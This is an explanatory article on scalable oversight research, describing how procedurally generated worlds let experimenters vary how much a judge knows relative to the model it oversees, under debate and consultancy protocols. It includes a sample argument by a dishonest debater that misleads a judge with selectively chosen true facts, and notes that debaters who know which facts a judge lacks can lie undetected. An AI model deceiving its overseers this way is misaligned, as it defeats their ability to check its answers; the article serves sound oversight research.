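# Varying the knowledge gap between overseer and model with procedurally generated worlds

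## Why overseers are tested in invented worlds

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising an AI system on tasks where the supervisor could not produce the answer and cannot easily check it. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) define it as the ability to supply reliable labels, reward signals or critiques in a way that still works after models reach broadly human-level performance. The supervisor, which may be a person or a weaker model, acts as a judge. It receives an answer, perhaps with arguments for it, and must decide whether the answer is right.

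Developers already depend on judgments of this kind. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method for turning a raw language model into an assistant, people score or rank the model's outputs, and training then pushes the model towards outputs that score well. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if the raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, training teaches the model to sound truthful, whether or not it is.

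A judge can fail in this way on ordinary questions. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes a case from a public dataset in which a user asked for the average cost of adding a second floor to a house, and an assistant replied that the passages it had retrieved did not settle the matter. A judge model that saw only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three separate runs. Once the judge could also see the passages, it flagged the reply, because one passage gave a price range per square foot. It had missed the error for lack of that fact, not because it reasoned poorly. The paper also compared three judge models, whose prices differ at least tenfold, on a larger set of items. The highest score without the source text was 0.587 and the lowest score with it was 0.775, where 0.5 is chance.

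The knowledge gap is the information relevant to the answer that the better informed party has and the judge lacks. A capability gap is a difference in reasoning ability between two parties who have the same facts. Overseers of very advanced systems would probably have to deal with both at once.

### Scoring the judge

Evaluating an oversight method means measuring how often the judge gets the answer right, which requires somebody to know the right answers. Nobody knows them in the cases where oversight matters most. If the best mathematicians cannot tell whether a long proof is sound, they cannot tell whether a judge was wrong to accept it. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) offers a partial solution. Experts who cannot name the correct option can often rule out some wrong ones, and enough of these exclusions make it possible to estimate a system's accuracy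 without an answer key. Most of the experiments discussed below instead use questions whose answers somebody does know, and keep that knowledge from the judge.

Ajeya Cotra proposed the standard design in 2021 under the name sandwiching. The experimenter picks a task on which a model is more capable than non-experts but less capable than experts. The non-experts then try to get reliable answers from the model without help from the experts, who only score the result at the end. Cotra's example was whether people with no clinical training could get a language model to give only sound medical advice, without consulting a clinician or a medical text. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies the design to users who lack the software expertise to specify or verify what a model builds for them.

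Bowman and colleagues ran an early version of this experiment, using an existing answer key in place of the experts. Participants answered specialised exam questions, and also questions about short stories of some 5,000 words that they had only five minutes to consult. When they could question a chat assistant, they beat the assistant alone by about ten percentage points and their own unaided scores by up to 36. But in each group of five, one participant working alone did far better than the other four (84% against 57% on the exam questions, 89% against 49% on the stories) and better than the model. The researchers reasonably excluded both people from the results, since the design requires participants who are weaker than the model. The gap between participants and model therefore depended on who happened to take part; the researchers had not set it and could not have widened it by a known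 amount.

### Replacing "thinks better" with "knows more"

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) had already created a knowledge gap on purpose. They wanted to test debate, a method meant for systems more capable than their judges, but existing systems were mostly weaker than people. According to Quanta Magazine, language models were too weak to try it on. So the researchers gave the agents information that the judge could not see, and limited how much of it the exchange could convey. In their words, they replaced "thinks better" with "knows more". The agents saw a whole image of a handwritten digit, while the judge, a small image classifier, saw only the few pixels the agents chose to reveal. With six pixels, the judge was 88.9% accurate, compared with 59.4% on random pixels. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2* later reran the experiment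 and added a single-agent comparison.

Substituting a gap in knowledge for a gap in reasoning ability makes the judge easy to score, because the experimenter has the information the judge lacks. It also lets current models, or even people, act as the stronger party. One objection is that missing facts and weaker reasoning are different handicaps. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) concedes that access to information "is only one way" in which future models may surpass their supervisors.

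Irving and colleagues also note that two agents cannot usefully debate how a coin landed if nobody ever reveals the coin. The judge needs some small piece of the hidden information that the agents cannot fake. In the digit experiment, the pixels were that piece. Later experiments with texts used software to confirm that quotations were verbatim.

An oversight protocol is the set of rules for how the judge and the informed models interact before the judge decides. Two protocols recur throughout this literature.

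In debate, two informed models argue for opposing answers, and the judge reads the exchange and picks one. The method depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues treat this claim as an empirical question.

In consultancy, one informed model argues for one answer and responds to the judge's questions. Michael and colleagues introduced it as a baseline and assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believes the consultant does no better than a coin flip.

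*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as the judge in consultancy. The artificial part is that the consultant must argue for the wrong answer half the time. In open consultancy, the model argues for whichever answer it prefers, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports no known public test in which another protocol beat open consultancy with human judges and a modern frontier model. A win for debate over a consultant with assigned answers is therefore a weaker result than it first appears.

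### From a withheld text to a generated world

Much of the work on debate since 2018 has created the knowledge gap by withholding a real text from the judge. Michael and colleagues used science fiction stories that the debaters had read and the judge had not. This worked well with human judges. In 91% of debates the judge's opening estimate lay between 45% and 55%, so the judges started with almost no useful knowledge. But the stories are in the public domain, and Michael and colleagues think GPT-4 probably saw them in training. A language model judge may therefore answer partly from memory, in which case the experimenter no longer knows how wide the gap is.

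Real texts also come with imperfect answer keys. When Michael and colleagues asked their debaters to review the official answers, the debaters rated 10% of them as entirely arguable and a further 3% as more likely wrong than right. That puts the best achievable score near 92.5%, so a judge who scores 84% is about eight points below it, not sixteen. Suitable material is also in short supply. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) uses 100 handwritten items, covering ten subtopics for each of ten scientific and technological developments that the public is unlikely to know. Such topics may not stay obscure for long, especially to the next generation of models.

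Procedural generation removes most of these difficulties. A program takes a random seed and a few numerical settings and produces a world, along with questions about it. One such world might have forty villages. Each village has a patron and a single road to another village, and a rule sends its grain tax to that other village's patron. If the question is who receives Ormel's grain tax, the program finds the answer by following the road from Ormel to Tasse and looking up Tasse's patron. The experimenter can give the informed model the whole world and remove the list of patrons from the judge's copy.

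No judge, human or machine, has prior knowledge of Ormel. The program computes the answer, so nobody can dispute it as long as the rules are consistent. Each new seed yields a new world, so an experimenter can ask thousands of questions and discard any that might have leaked into a training set. The generation parameters are numbers, so the experimenter can also raise the number of villages from forty to four hundred, lengthen the chain from question to answer from one road to six, or withhold fifty facts from the judge instead of five. A short story has no such parameters, and although an experimenter can cut it, there is no way to get the same story with twice as many relevant facts.

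An invented world doesn't have to come from a program in this strict sense. *Limited verification can hurt debate oversight* used a language model to write page-length descriptions of three fictional continents and 106 questions about them. Because the continents are fictional, prior knowledge doesn't help answer the questions. But the instructions called for answers with some uncertainty, so no program could compute the answer key, and the worlds have no setting for size or depth.

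At the opposite extreme, *Synthetic scalable oversight* proposes worlds without language. Each world is a random graph of claims whose truth the generator fixes in advance and hides from the agents, which are neural networks with fewer than 10,000 parameters in total. A protocol that rewards honesty on small problems may stop doing so on large ones. Researchers could catch this failure directly, instead of extrapolating from small problems, by generating problems of any size with known answers. So far the experiments cover only cooperation on mathematical proofs, and the debate versions are still proposals. A debate protocol might also look very good in worlds where arguments cluster tightly and very bad in worlds where they don't. For this reason, the proposal describes making the generator realistic as the most important and hardest part of the work. The same concern applies to the forty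 villages, because researchers who control the design of a world also have to justify it.

### One gap, or a series of gaps

Withholding a text usually creates only one size of knowledge gap, because the judge either has the passage or doesn't. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested both conditions. On questions about an article, their model judges did better after a debate than when they answered without the article, and no better than when they had it. Another of their test sets, a collection of logic problems, was synthetic, but the judge and debaters saw the same material, so there was no knowledge gap. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that, across several such experiments, debate's advantage over consultancy weakens once the judge can see the passage. The size of the gap evidently matters,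 but testing only these two conditions cannot show where between them the change happens.

A generator lets the experimenter hide 5, 10, 20 and then 40 facts, measuring the judge's accuracy each time. An oversight curve plots this accuracy, under a given protocol, against the size of the knowledge gap. Suppose every question has two possible answers. When nothing is hidden, accuracy is whatever the judge can manage with all the facts, which may well be below 100%. As the gap grows, the accuracy of a judge without help falls towards 50%, while that of a judge who keeps all the facts stays roughly level, as long as the questions get no harder. If the protocol helps, its curve lies between these two, and its height between them shows the share of the lost accuracy that the protocol recovers.

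Testing at a single knowledge gap cannot show how quickly the judge's accuracy falls as the gap widens. Two hypothetical protocols could both bring the judge to 90% accuracy with five hidden facts, but with forty, one could still give 86% and the other only 58%. An experiment run only at five would rate them equal, and a developer who relied on it might choose the one that falls to 58%.

In practice, accuracy may not rise steadily as the knowledge gap narrows. Kumar and colleagues gave a small language model none, half or all of the material it needed to answer a set of questions, and its accuracy went from 32% to 78% to 93%. Most of the gain came with the first half, though this model was answering questions rather than judging. In a separate test, a judge given the most relevant 11% of the source kept 98% of its ability to find errors. The amount of text withheld is therefore a poor measure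 of the gap, and the number of hidden facts could be too if most of them are irrelevant to the question. Accuracy can also fall as the gap narrows. In the experiment with the invented continents, judges who could check one or two claims against the text did worse than judges who could check none.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) drew a comparable curve for the capability gap in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. They rated models as overseers and as opponents in several games and fitted their skill in each role against their general ability. In the debate game, on most question sets, the judge's rating rose with ability while the debaters' stayed flat. The researchers wanted numbers because most guarantees for this layered kind of oversight have been qualitative, whereas regulators hold aircraft to a stated fatality rate per flight hour, and the same reason applies to knowledge gaps.

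No published experiment appears to have plotted judge accuracy against a setting of a world generator. The work on invented continents comes closest, since it varied how many claims the judge could check, but it kept the worlds the same. The value of such a plot depends on whether researchers can use the setting to widen the knowledge gap without changing anything else, and on whether the curve predicts anything about gaps wider than those measured.

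## What world size, rule depth and hidden facts each change

A judge can answer a question about a generated world incorrectly because the world is large, because the answer depends on a long chain of facts, or because some of those facts are missing from the judge's copy. A generator can have a parameter for each. Raising any of them tends to lower accuracy, but only hiding facts removes information the judge needs.

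Suppose the question is again who receives Ormel's grain tax. If the world grows from forty villages to four hundred, the judge has ten times as many entries to search, but still only has to follow one road and look up one patron. If the rule sends the tax along six roads instead of one, the judge has more steps to follow and more chances to make a mistake. A careful judge with enough time would get both versions right. If the experimenter removes the list of patrons, time and care don't help, because the judge's copy of the world fits many answers equally well.

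Kumar and colleagues explain this with the data-processing inequality, the information-theory result that processing a signal cannot add information about its source.

### PhantomWiki's universe size and recursion depth

*PhantomWiki* (Gong, Stankevičiūtė et al., 2025) describes a generator with adjustable size and depth. The generator first builds family trees by repeatedly picking a person and adding a parent or child until the population reaches the chosen number. It then makes random pairs of people friends and gives everyone a name, a date of birth that fits the family tree, one of over 300 jobs and one of over 600 hobbies. Fixed sentence templates turn these facts into a short article about each person, with lines such as "The hobby of David is birdwatching." The researchers also tried having a language model write the articles, but it introduced factual errors.

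The questions come from a grammar, a small set of rewriting rules. One rule produces "Who is the friend of David?", and applying the rules repeatedly produces "Who is the nephew of the friend of the brother of David?" For each question, the program also writes a matching query in Prolog, a logic programming language, which finds every correct answer from the underlying facts. Generating a world of 100,000 people with its questions takes about six minutes on eight processor cores. Gong and colleagues built PhantomWiki to test how well models find and combine information, so the models could consult every article. An oversight experiment would also have to hide some facts.

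PhantomWiki's setting for world size is universe size, the number of people. Its other main setting, recursion depth, is a less direct measure of rule depth. It limits how many times the grammar may expand a question, and a limit of 20 gives chains of at most about eight relations, mixed with much shorter ones. Relations also take different numbers of steps to work out, because the articles mention only immediate family. Finding a nephew takes two steps (a sibling, then that sibling's son), and finding a second cousin takes five. An experimenter should therefore plot accuracy against the number of reasoning steps in each question, which the generator records, rather than against recursion depth.

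Gong and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Gemini-1.5-Flash, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-R1-32B, which date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer models would probably score higher. They scored answers by F1, which penalises both wrong and missing names and has a maximum of 100. When the prompt contained every article and worked examples of step-by-step reasoning, increasing the number of people from 50 to 500 lowered GPT-4o's score from 51 to 41 and DeepSeek-R1-32B's from 52 to 20. With 5,000 people, the articles no longer fitted in the prompt.

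The loss was much smaller when a model could look up articles while answering. GPT-4o then scored 39 with 50 people, 37 with 500 and 37 with 5,000, although the researchers ran it on only one world of each size. Llama-3.3-70B scored 36, 36 and 31. GPT-4o lost only about two points when the world grew a hundredfold, so most of the difficulty that size adds is in searching, and a good search method removes most of it.

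The number of reasoning steps had a larger effect, which was also harder to avoid. In a world of only 50 people, models that had all the articles, or could look them up, were almost perfect on the shortest questions, but their scores fell steadily as the number of steps increased. Models that received four articles chosen in advance scored close to zero from five steps onwards, because nobody can tell which article about a nephew is needed, for example, before reading who David's friend is.

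Deeper questions also require some extra searching. Kabra, Selvam and colleagues (2026), in *PhantomEnvironments*, trained small models to search PhantomWiki worlds. The number of searches by their Qwen2.5 models grew roughly in line with the number of links in the question. Moving the trained models from a world of 1,000 people to one of 10,000 lowered their scores only slightly.

World size can also change how many facts a question requires. PhantomWiki picks hobbies at random from a fixed list, so in a world of 5,000 people, about eight share each hobby. In a world of 50, most hobbies belong to no one and few belong to more than one person. A question about "the person whose hobby is birdwatching" therefore involves tracing more people in the larger world, and the judge needs more facts to answer it. Starting each question from a named person avoids this.

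Another option is to keep the relevant part of the world fixed and add irrelevant material around it. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) describes a test that places two necessary facts among irrelevant sentences drawn from a pool of 66,834. In texts of about 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), every frontier model tested scored at least 0.98 on giving the right answer with the right evidence. The question stays the same in longer texts, so any drop in score must come from trouble finding or combining the two facts.

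Padding also does little harm to models acting as judges. In Kumar and colleagues' experiments, burying the source among ten irrelevant documents reduced the share of errors a judge found by two to five percentage points, much less than removing the source did.

### How hidden facts lower accuracy

A simple model shows how hidden facts and rule depth combine. Suppose a yes/no question depends on d facts, and the judge holds each of them with probability q, independently of the others. A judge who holds all d facts answers correctly. A judge who lacks even one has to flip a coin. The chance of holding all of them is q multiplied by itself d times, or q^d, so the judge's accuracy without help is

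q^d × 1 + (1 − q^d) × ½ = (1 + q^d) / 2.

PhantomWiki can generate questions that fit this model. In *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning*, Kabra, Yin and colleagues (2026) restricted its relationships to immediate family and friends and dropped questions that involve counting. A question of difficulty d then requires exactly d articles, and their worlds of 25 people gave difficulties from one to nine.

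If the experimenter hides a fifth of all facts (q = 0.8), the judge is right 90% of the time on questions that need one fact and 58% on questions that need eight. The same share of hidden facts can leave the judge well informed or nearly ignorant, depending on the question, so readers can't tell how wide the gap was from a paper that reports only the share.

The number of hidden facts is no better on its own, because its effect depends on world size. A world of forty villages has eighty facts (forty roads and forty patrons). Hiding sixteen of them at random makes q 0.8, and the judge is right about 70% of the time on questions that need four facts. In a world of four hundred villages, hiding sixteen facts makes q 0.98, and the judge is right about 96% of the time on the same kind of question. Enlarging the world while keeping the number of hidden facts fixed therefore narrows the gap, though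 an experimenter might think it makes the task harder.

Hiding facts that don't bear on the question creates no knowledge gap. If the answer depends on Ormel's road and Tasse's patron, hiding the patrons of the other 39 villages doesn't affect the judge's ability to answer. Kumar and colleagues state more generally that a judge loses nothing by confusing two possible worlds if every answer should get the same verdict in both. For a single question, hidden facts matter only if their absence leaves both "yes" and "no" possible. Because the program computes each answer from specific facts, it can count how many of them are hidden from the judge for each question.

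The formula makes several assumptions that real generators can break, including that each fact appears only once. PhantomWiki's article on Dino Beltran names Shelli Beltran as his wife, and her article names him as her husband, so removing one article may not hide the marriage. Suppose every fact appears in two places, and the experimenter removes each statement with probability 0.2. The judge loses a fact only if both statements are removed, so q is 0.96. On questions that need eight facts, accuracy is 86% instead of 58%.

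The coin flip is another assumption, which holds only if "yes" and "no" are equally common at every depth and the judge's remaining facts don't hint at the answer. Generators don't balance their answers automatically. *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026) uses logic questions with three possible answers, one of them "Unknown". Before the questions were rebalanced, "Unknown" was the correct answer to 69% of them at depth 0 and 3% at depth 5. A judge who always answered "Unknown" would have scored much lower on deeper questions without having lost any information.

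The formula also leaves out mistakes in reasoning. Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, point out that a small chance of error at each step accumulates, even for a model that follows the right method. Suppose a judge gets each step right 97% of the time, and any mistake again reduces the final answer to a coin flip. On questions with eight steps, a judge who holds every fact is right 89% of the time, and one who lacks a fifth of them is right 57% of the time. Depth lowers both figures, but only the 32-point difference between them is due to the missing facts. An experiment that measured only the uninformed judge could not separate the effect of missing facts from that of reasoning mistakes.

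### The gap in bits, and its ceiling

Accuracy mixes what the judge knows with how well the judge reasons and guesses. Information theory offers a measure of the knowledge gap alone. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin flip. If A is the answer, J the facts the judge holds and M the facts the informed model holds, the gap is

H(A | J) − H(A | M),

where H(A | J) is the average uncertainty about the answer, in bits, that remains for an ideal reasoner who holds the facts J. When the informed model holds the whole world, the second term is zero. Under the assumptions of the simple model, the judge has no uncertainty when it holds all d facts and one full bit when it doesn't, so the gap is 1 − q^d. Because the measure assumes perfect reasoning, deepening a question without hiding anything leaves the gap at zero, however badly an actual judge then performs.

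This figure depends on how the judge's uncertainty is spread across questions, as well as on the judge's accuracy. With q at 0.8 and one fact needed, the judge is certain on four questions out of five and entirely unsure on the fifth, so the judge is right 90% of the time and the gap is 0.2 bits. A judge who is also right 90% of the time but is equally unsure about every question has about 0.47 bits of uncertainty left.

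The table shows how the quantities change with depth when q stays at 0.8 and the judge makes no mistakes in reasoning.

| Facts needed (d) | Judge holds them all | Judge's accuracy alone | Gap in bits | Relevant facts missing, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 90% | 0.20 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 64% | 82% | 0.36 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 41% | 70% | 0.59 | 0.8 |
| 8 | 17% | 58% | 0.83 | 1.6 |
| 16 | 3% | 51% | 0.97 | 3.2 |
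| 32 | 0.1% | 50% | 1.00 | 6.4 |

The knowledge gap on a yes/no question is at most one bit. Once the judge can only guess, hiding more facts cannot widen it. The gap can reach this limit at the first setting. If the experimenter removes the whole list of patrons, for example, the judge has only a 50% chance of answering any question about grain tax correctly, whether the tax travels along one road or six.

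Open questions have a higher ceiling, which rises with world size. If each of 50 people is equally likely to be the answer, a judge who knows nothing is missing 5.6 bits. With 5,000 people, the judge is missing 12.3 bits, and a blind guess is right once in 5,000 tries instead of once in 50. An experimenter can vary world size without changing the ceiling by offering the judge two possible answers at every size.

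After the gap reaches its ceiling, the amount the judge would have to be told and to check keeps growing. The informed model could in principle close a one-bit gap with the single word "yes", but the judge would have no reason to believe it. To have good reason to accept the answer, the judge needs the missing facts and some way of testing them. In the table's last row that means more than six facts per question, four times as many as at a depth of eight, although the gap has grown only from 0.83 bits to 1.00. Larger worlds also increase the amount of information the judge needs, because identifying one village takes about 5.3 bits when there are forty and 8.6 when there are four hundred.

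The number of facts the judge lacks matters for any protocol that limits the length of the exchange, as Irving and colleagues did when they let their agents reveal only six pixels. A debate with room for three facts might work well when the judge lacks two and fail when the judge lacks six, even though the judge alone would score about 50% in both cases. An oversight curve plotted against bits would put these two cases at almost the same point. The number of relevant facts missing per question is a better horizontal axis, and measurements should continue well beyond the point where the unaided judge starts guessing.

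### Choosing one parameter to vary

The choice of parameter depends on what the experiment is meant to find out.

| Parameter | Question it suits | What to hold constant |
|---|---|---|
| World size | Can the protocol direct the judge to the facts that matter? | Depth, answer format, and the number of relevant facts missing |
| Rule depth | Can the judge follow and check a long argument? | World size, and the number of relevant facts missing |
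| Hidden facts | Can the protocol make up for what the judge does not know? | The world and the questions |

Hiding facts is the obvious way to study the knowledge gap. The experimenter can ask the same question about the same world several times, removing one more necessary fact from the judge's copy each time and using a different judge for each version. Even an ideal judge has to guess once one necessary fact is missing, so this design mostly measures how much information a protocol can convey. To widen the gap gradually, the experimenter can instead increase the share of questions for which the judge lacks a necessary fact.

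Rule depth is closer to a test of ability, and at high depth even the informed model may get the answer wrong. It is still useful for studying debate, where a dishonest debater can hide an error anywhere in a long chain of reasoning. The experimenter might hide exactly one necessary fact from the judge at depths of two, four and eight. At every depth, the unaided judge would be guessing and would need only one fact, so a fall in accuracy under debate would point to the length of the argument as the cause. Keeping the share of hidden facts constant instead would widen the knowledge gap as the chains grew.

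A setting may also not have the effect its name suggests. In *PhantomEnvironments*, Kabra and colleagues added conditions to some questions, such as asking for a friend "whose hobby is reading", which should have made the questions more complex. But a rare hobby leads directly to the right article, and the models learned to paste the whole question into the search box instead of working through the chain.

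Some researchers combine several parameters into one measure of difficulty. *SPARK* (2026) gives each generated problem a score between 0 and 1, which for logic problems is based on the length of the chain and the number of distracting facts. *LongZero* (2026), which generates fictional worlds as training material, combines the length of the text, the number of links and the number of misleading facts. A combined measure is convenient for sorting problems from easy to hard, but it is a poor horizontal axis for an oversight curve, because very different gaps can produce the same accuracy. In the simple model, a judge is right about 70% of the time when 59% of facts are hidden and one is needed, when 20% are hidden and four are needed, or when 11% are hidden and eight are needed. A protocol might have to supply a single fact in the first case and support a chain of eight in the last.

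An experimenter also can't safely change several parameters at once and subtract their separate effects afterwards, because the effect of one can depend on the value of another. Malek and colleagues asked models to count how often certain words appeared in a paragraph, and credited a model if any of five attempts succeeded. GPT-4o solved every problem with one word to count, whether the paragraph was shorter or longer. With six words, it solved 75% of the problems in the shorter paragraphs and 30% in the longer ones. Each figure rests on only twenty problems, but a difference of that size is unlikely to be chance. Malek and colleagues also note that text length usually rises with the parameters that add computation, so an experimenter may change both while intending to change only one.

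*Beyond Context Length* (Qin, Barker and colleagues, 2026) found a milder version of this in 6,550 questions about real documents, using GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and two Qwen models. Doubling the reasoning depth was associated with about as large a fall in score as doubling the length of the text. Moving from relatively short to relatively long texts was associated with a loss of 1.1 percentage points when the necessary passages were close together and 2.0 points when they were scattered. The study is observational, so other differences between the documents may explain part of these losses. It also had to estimate depth after the fact, and its two annotator models agreed on the exact depth of only 65.6% of the questions. A generator avoids that problem by fixing the depth in advance.

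The remedy is to vary one parameter at a time, or several in a full grid. In the 3D survival worlds of *Avalon* (Albrecht, Fetterman and colleagues, 2022), researchers could widen a gap that an agent had to jump and leave everything else unchanged. *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026) describes two sets of tests. One varies the length of the text together with the position of the facts, and the other fixes the length and varies only how the facts are spread. *QMFOL* (2026) presents a grid of 2,880 logic problems with four depths, four widths and five numbers of distracting facts, so a researcher can compare problems that differ in only one respect.

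Five levels each of world size, rule depth and hidden facts make 125 combinations, which would require 25,000 judgments at 200 per combination. That is feasible with a language model as judge, but not with people who spend several minutes on each debate. A study with human judges would do better to vary the number of missing relevant facts at one world size and one rule depth, then repeat two or three of those settings in a larger world.

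## Generating the world and dividing its facts between model and judge

An experimenter can set how many relevant facts the judge is missing only if the generator records which facts each answer depends on. The generator therefore creates the facts first, as database entries, and a program derives the questions, the answers and the judge's copy of the database from them. A world of 40 people is enough to show each step.

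### Building a world of forty people

The experimenter first chooses the kinds of entity and the relations between them. Here the only entities are people, and each person has exactly one mentor, one guild and one home, which makes 120 facts. "Ilvan's mentor" therefore always refers to one person.

The program then draws a world from a random seed, a number that fixes all its random choices, so anyone with the seed can rebuild the same world. It randomly labels 20 of the 40 people Salt and the other 20 Glass, gives everyone a home in one of five quarters, and picks each person's mentor from the other 39. If two people mentor each other, it draws again, because each would then be their own mentor's mentor.

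Some sets of rules are impossible to satisfy. If each of 40 people has a mentor among the 40, anyone who follows the chain of mentors eventually returns to a person already visited. Adding a rule that mentors are older than their pupils would leave the program searching forever. Generators that invent rules as well as facts face this problem more often, and the one in *Beyond Factual Knowledge* (2026) checks every generated rule for consistency.

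Six of the 40 people might look like this in Prolog, the logic language that PhantomWiki also uses:

```
mentor(ilvan, joreth).   guild(ilvan, glass).   home(ilvan, mill).
mentor(joreth, peska).   guild(joreth, salt).   home(joreth, quay).
mentor(peska, wenlo).    guild(peska, glass).   home(peska, quay).
mentor(wenlo, harrik).   guild(wenlo, salt).    home(wenlo, quay).
mentor(harrik, peska).   guild(harrik, salt).   home(harrik, orchard).
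mentor(tolm, peska).     guild(tolm, salt).     home(tolm, quay).
```

Suppose the question is whether Ilvan's mentor's mentor is in the Salt guild. A solver, a program that derives answers from the facts, runs this query:

```
?- mentor(ilvan, Y), mentor(Y, Z), guild(Z, G).
```

It finds that Y is Joreth, Z is Peska and G is Glass, so the answer is no. The answer depends on the three facts the program matched, which it saves with the question. The generator in *Beyond Factual Knowledge* similarly stores the depth, intermediate proofs and full derivation for its multi-step questions.

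The next step turns the facts into text. The simplest method fills in fixed templates to produce sentences such as "The mentor of Ilvan is Joreth", then prints them in random order.

The questions need wrong answers as well as right ones. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own* (2025), which itself uses subjective questions, cites an earlier argument that datasets for scalable oversight should have verifiable answers and allow incorrect ones to be generated. The solver makes the answers verifiable. The wrong answer to a yes/no question is the opposite of the right one, but "yes" and "no" must be equally common. Some people mentor several others, so in a given world far more than half the population may have a Salt member as their mentor's mentor. The program corrects this by keeping, say, ten questions with the answer "yes" and ten with the answer "no" from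 each world. A world of 40 people has only 40 questions of this form, and the program keeps 20 of them, so a study that needs 1,000 questions would use 50 worlds.

An open question, such as "Who is Ilvan's mentor's mentor?", needs a wrong name that the judge cannot rule out at once. Chung, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, show how to create one. They test web agents on 1,800 tasks, such as finding a bag that meets certain conditions. They generate each task together with its world so that exactly one item fits. For many tasks, they add items that have the same title, price and category as the right one and differ only in a detail shown on the item's own page, such as the seller. In the 40-person world, a good wrong answer would likewise be consistent with everything in the judge's copy. If the judge doesn't know who Joreth's mentor is, Tolm would be a good wrong answer,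 but Ilvan would not, because Joreth is Ilvan's mentor and the rules forbid two people from mentoring each other.

Finally, the program decides what the judge receives. Here it removes 24 of the 120 facts at random. The judge's copy of the same six people might then be:

| Person | Mentor | Guild | Home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilvan | Joreth | Glass | *missing* |
| Joreth | Peska | Salt | Quay |
| Peska | Wenlo | *missing* | Quay |
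| Wenlo | *missing* | Salt | Quay |
| Harrik | Peska | Salt | Orchard |
| Tolm | Peska | Salt | Quay |

Three facts are missing from these rows, but only Peska's guild is needed to answer the question. In 1,000 questions like this one, the judge would on average have all three necessary facts for 509, lack one for 390, lack two for 94 and lack all three for 7. If the judge answers those 509 correctly and guesses on the rest, its accuracy is about 75%.

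Now suppose a dishonest debater has to argue that Ilvan's mentor's mentor is in the Salt guild. It could write:

> Ilvan's mentor is Joreth, and Joreth's mentor is Peska. Peska has trained Joreth, Harrik and Tolm, who are all in the Salt guild, as is Peska's mentor, Wenlo. Peska lives on the Quay, as do Joreth, Tolm and Wenlo.

Every sentence in the argument is true, and the judge can confirm each one in the table. But the argument provides no evidence for its conclusion, because the program assigned guilds without regard to mentors or homes. The debater picked facts that happen to suggest the wrong answer, and a larger world would contain more such coincidences. Human consultants do something similar. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, many of the judges' errors in the human consultancies run by Michael and colleagues came from consultants who obscured the relevant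 evidence.

### What the judge may see or ask

The honest debater can reply that Peska is in the Glass guild, but the dishonest one can deny it. A judge who cannot check Peska's guild has little reason to prefer either claim. Experimenters can limit the judge's access to the world in four main ways, which differ in how far a debater can back up a true claim.

In the simplest arrangement, the judge sees the question and the arguments but nothing of the world. Some of the judges in *limited verification can hurt debate oversight* worked this way. The judge has no partial copy of the world to search for clues, but the size of the knowledge gap is fixed, and the judge can catch a lie only if the debaters' statements are inconsistent.

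Giving the judge a random share of the facts allows much finer control, since the experimenter can choose how many to hide. The visible facts also discourage lying, provided the debaters don't know which facts are missing. With a fifth of the facts hidden, a false claim about a randomly chosen fact has an 80% chance of contradicting the judge's copy. A debater who knows which facts are missing can lie about them without contradicting that copy. Experimenters should therefore decide in advance whether debaters see the judge's copy, and report the decision.

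Facts can be hidden according to what an observer could see, rather than at random. *CivWorldBench* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) generates worlds with Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which computer-run civilisations trade, form alliances and fight. The game engine records everything, including personality traits that no player can see. The benchmark presents the same worlds in two forms, a report covering all civilisations and the view of one civilisation, which the game limits to what that player could observe. Real overseers probably have similar gaps in their knowledge, knowing their own surroundings well and distant ones hardly at all. However, the questions in the one-civilisation setting cover only civilisations that the player has met, so a difference in score between the two settings doesn't come from the missing information alone.

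Verified quotations suit continuous prose, where it is hard to remove a single fact. The judge sees none of the text at first, and software confirms that each passage a debater quotes appears in it. But the debaters then decide which facts the judge learns. In a world made of short fixed sentences, this can make the task trivial, because the honest debater can settle the debate by quoting "The guild of Peska is Glass." A limit on quotations restores some difficulty if it is lower than the number of facts the judge lacks. With eight missing facts and room for three quotations, the judge would have to take the other five on trust or infer them from how the debaters respond to each other.

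The last arrangement gives the judge a fixed number of queries to an oracle, a program or model that answers from the full text. In *limited verification can hurt debate oversight*, the judge could ask whether the text supported an assertion, and the oracle returned "yes", "no" or "not addressed". Most runs allowed zero, one, two or five queries. This method lets the experimenter count exactly how much checking the judge did.

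Debate could also reduce the number of queries a judge needs. A judge working alone would need five or six yes/no questions to find an unknown mentor among 39 candidates. Once a debater has named Peska, the judge can confirm or refute the claim with a single query. Theoretical work on debate relies on the same reduction. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) analyses a protocol in which the debaters carry out a long computation and the judge resolves their dispute with a number of oracle queries that grows more slowly than the size of the problem.

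The drawback is that the result depends on how well the judge chooses its queries and how reliable the oracle is. A language model acting as oracle can misread the text, as happened in the fictional-continent debates. Manifund's *Testing failure modes of debate style AI control schemes*, a funding proposal for a follow-up, proposes redesigning the oracle while keeping tight control over what the judge can learn. A reliable oracle is easier to build in a generated world, because a program can look up the answer in the database. The experimenter can also add errors at a known rate. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026) does this in a synthetic search task, where the simulated document reader has an error rate between 3% and 13%, depending on its load.

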